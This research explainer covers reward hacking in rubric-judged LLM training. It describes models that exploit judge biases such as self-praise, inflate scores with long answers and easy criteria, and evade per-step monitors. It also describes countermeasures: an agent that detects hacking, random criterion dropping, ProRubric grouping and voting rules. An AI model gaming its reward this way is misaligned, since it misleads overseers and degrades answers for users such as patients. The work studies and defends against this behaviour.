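The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value below 1 means that successful answers had the feature less often. Features with a low ratio took longer to become common, probably because training on successful answers didn't incidentally reinforce them. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern also held with other bonus sizes.

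Reward hacking sometimes reduced performance severely. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the clean judge raised the score to 47.4, while training with the judge that favored self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the two settings without hacking, the researchers think the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. A training run with no visible hacking therefore doesn't show that the judge is sound, since the model might learn to exploit a weakness in a longer run.

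Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in the training records without knowing the bias. It found all six cases, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three cases. However, each run had only one simple bias, while real judges have many that overlap. The "clean" judge was also a language model, so the experiment counts any biases it had as part of true quality.

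### Dropping criteria at random

If the same criteria bring a reward at every step, a model can rely on a cheap trick that satisfies some of them. For example, opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organised" whatever the content. Yang and colleagues make such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

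Here m_k is 1 if the step keeps criterion k and 0 if it drops it. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same selected criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The step always keeps at least three criteria.

Suppose one answer leads the group's average by 6 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both answers lead by 3 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, while the second's is between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. Training therefore gets a steadier signal in favour of answers that are better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

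They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, check the answers on separate benchmarks. These are Claude's average scores late in training:

| Task and model size | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
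| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest improvements were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

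The peaks were nearly the same in most cases, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from this method. Finding that moment requires a trusted second judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Most of the results come from one training run each, so the smaller differences could be chance. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria were too few to describe a good answer.

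Rubrics often repeat the same demand in different words. If a step drops each of three near-copies with probability one half, all three disappear only one time in eight, so the demand usually still counts. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, which added another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Neither version can add a criterion that nobody wrote. Over many steps, the model is still scored on the same criteria on average, so an answer that the full rubric wrongly scores above a better one will still score higher on average.

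### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on the weighted sum, under which easy criteria can make up for a missing essential one. Its method, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. If W_g is the combined weight of group g, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{i \in g} s_i}{\sum_g W_g}.$$

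In the fever example, suppose the groups are when to get help (weight 7), care at home (4) and presentation (2). Answer A still gets 7/13, or 0.54. Answer B loses all 7 points for the first group because it doesn't urge immediate care, so its score falls to 6/13, or 0.46, and it now ranks below A.

Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, which the model meets 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it meets 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, a small improvement on the hard criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The same improvement on an easy criterion raises it in proportion to only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With an equally weighted sum, both improvements would raise the reward by the same amount.

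A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on each paragraph. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group regardless of what else the answer contains.

The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness in medicine. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and its grades matched physicians' grades almost as well as physicians' grades matched each other.

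| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups that must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The model trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The ProRubric model used 5,300 characters and met both. It also averaged higher on the seven benchmarks, 46.9 against 45.6.

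Mahmoud and colleagues blamed missing criteria for the reversal they found, but these results suggest that the rule for combining criteria matters too. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Missing criteria may still explain much of the loss, since about two thirds of it remained.

In medicine, a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did about as well as ProRubric, which suggests that much of a rubric's value can come from writing the criteria down, even without adding up separate marks. In science, though, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while neither a single score nor grouping without rewriting recovered more than 3.2.

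A model trained with ProRubric scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric adds the groups' scores together, so the model can still make up for failing one group by satisfying others. Its answers were also still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Merging all the groups into one prevents the model from compensating in this way, but about two thirds of the sets of answers then got identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them.

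The method also depends on a judge that enforces every part of a compound requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common error was giving credit when only some parts were met, so a weak judge could undo much of the benefit.

Selecting answers for fine-tuning is a gentler way to use the rubric, and it may also help. Fine-tuning on a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Part of that gain may come from the quality of the original answers. The same training also lowered the 4B model's score on difficult science questions from 41.1 to 36.0.

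### When several judges vote

A panel can reduce individual errors, but combining its marks creates another problem when several criteria must all be met. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem in courts with more than one judge, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit extended the analysis to group decisions in general.

Suppose three judges assess a network defence that succeeds only if the data are intact and the intruder is gone:

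| Judge | Data intact? | Intruder gone? | Would pass the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so a program that requires a majority on each criterion would pass the defence, even though only one judge would. If there were three required criteria and each judge objected to a different one, every criterion would still pass, and the program would accept work that no judge would accept.

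Each judge is consistent, and neither way of counting is simply a mistake. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of verdicts for every combination of consistent judges if it treats all judges alike and all questions alike.

The choice of rule also affects how often the panel is wrong. Suppose each judge is right about each criterion 80% of the time and all errors are independent. A majority is then right about one criterion with a probability of

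$$0.8^3 + 3 \cdot 0.8^2 \cdot 0.2 \approx 0.90,$$

and about both with a probability of about 0.80. If the judges vote on the whole defence instead, each of them passes a good one only 64% of the time. A panel could also require every judge to say yes to every criterion.

| Rule | A good defence passes | A defence that fails one criterion passes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each criterion | 80% | 9% |
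| Majority on the whole defence | 70% | 7% |
| Every judge says yes to everything | 26% | 0.4% |

The strictest rule, which requires unanimous support for every criterion, avoids the paradox because it passes work exactly when every judge would. An owner deciding whether to reconnect a hospital's computers after an attack might accept the rule's many false alarms, but a model trained with it would very rarely receive a reward.
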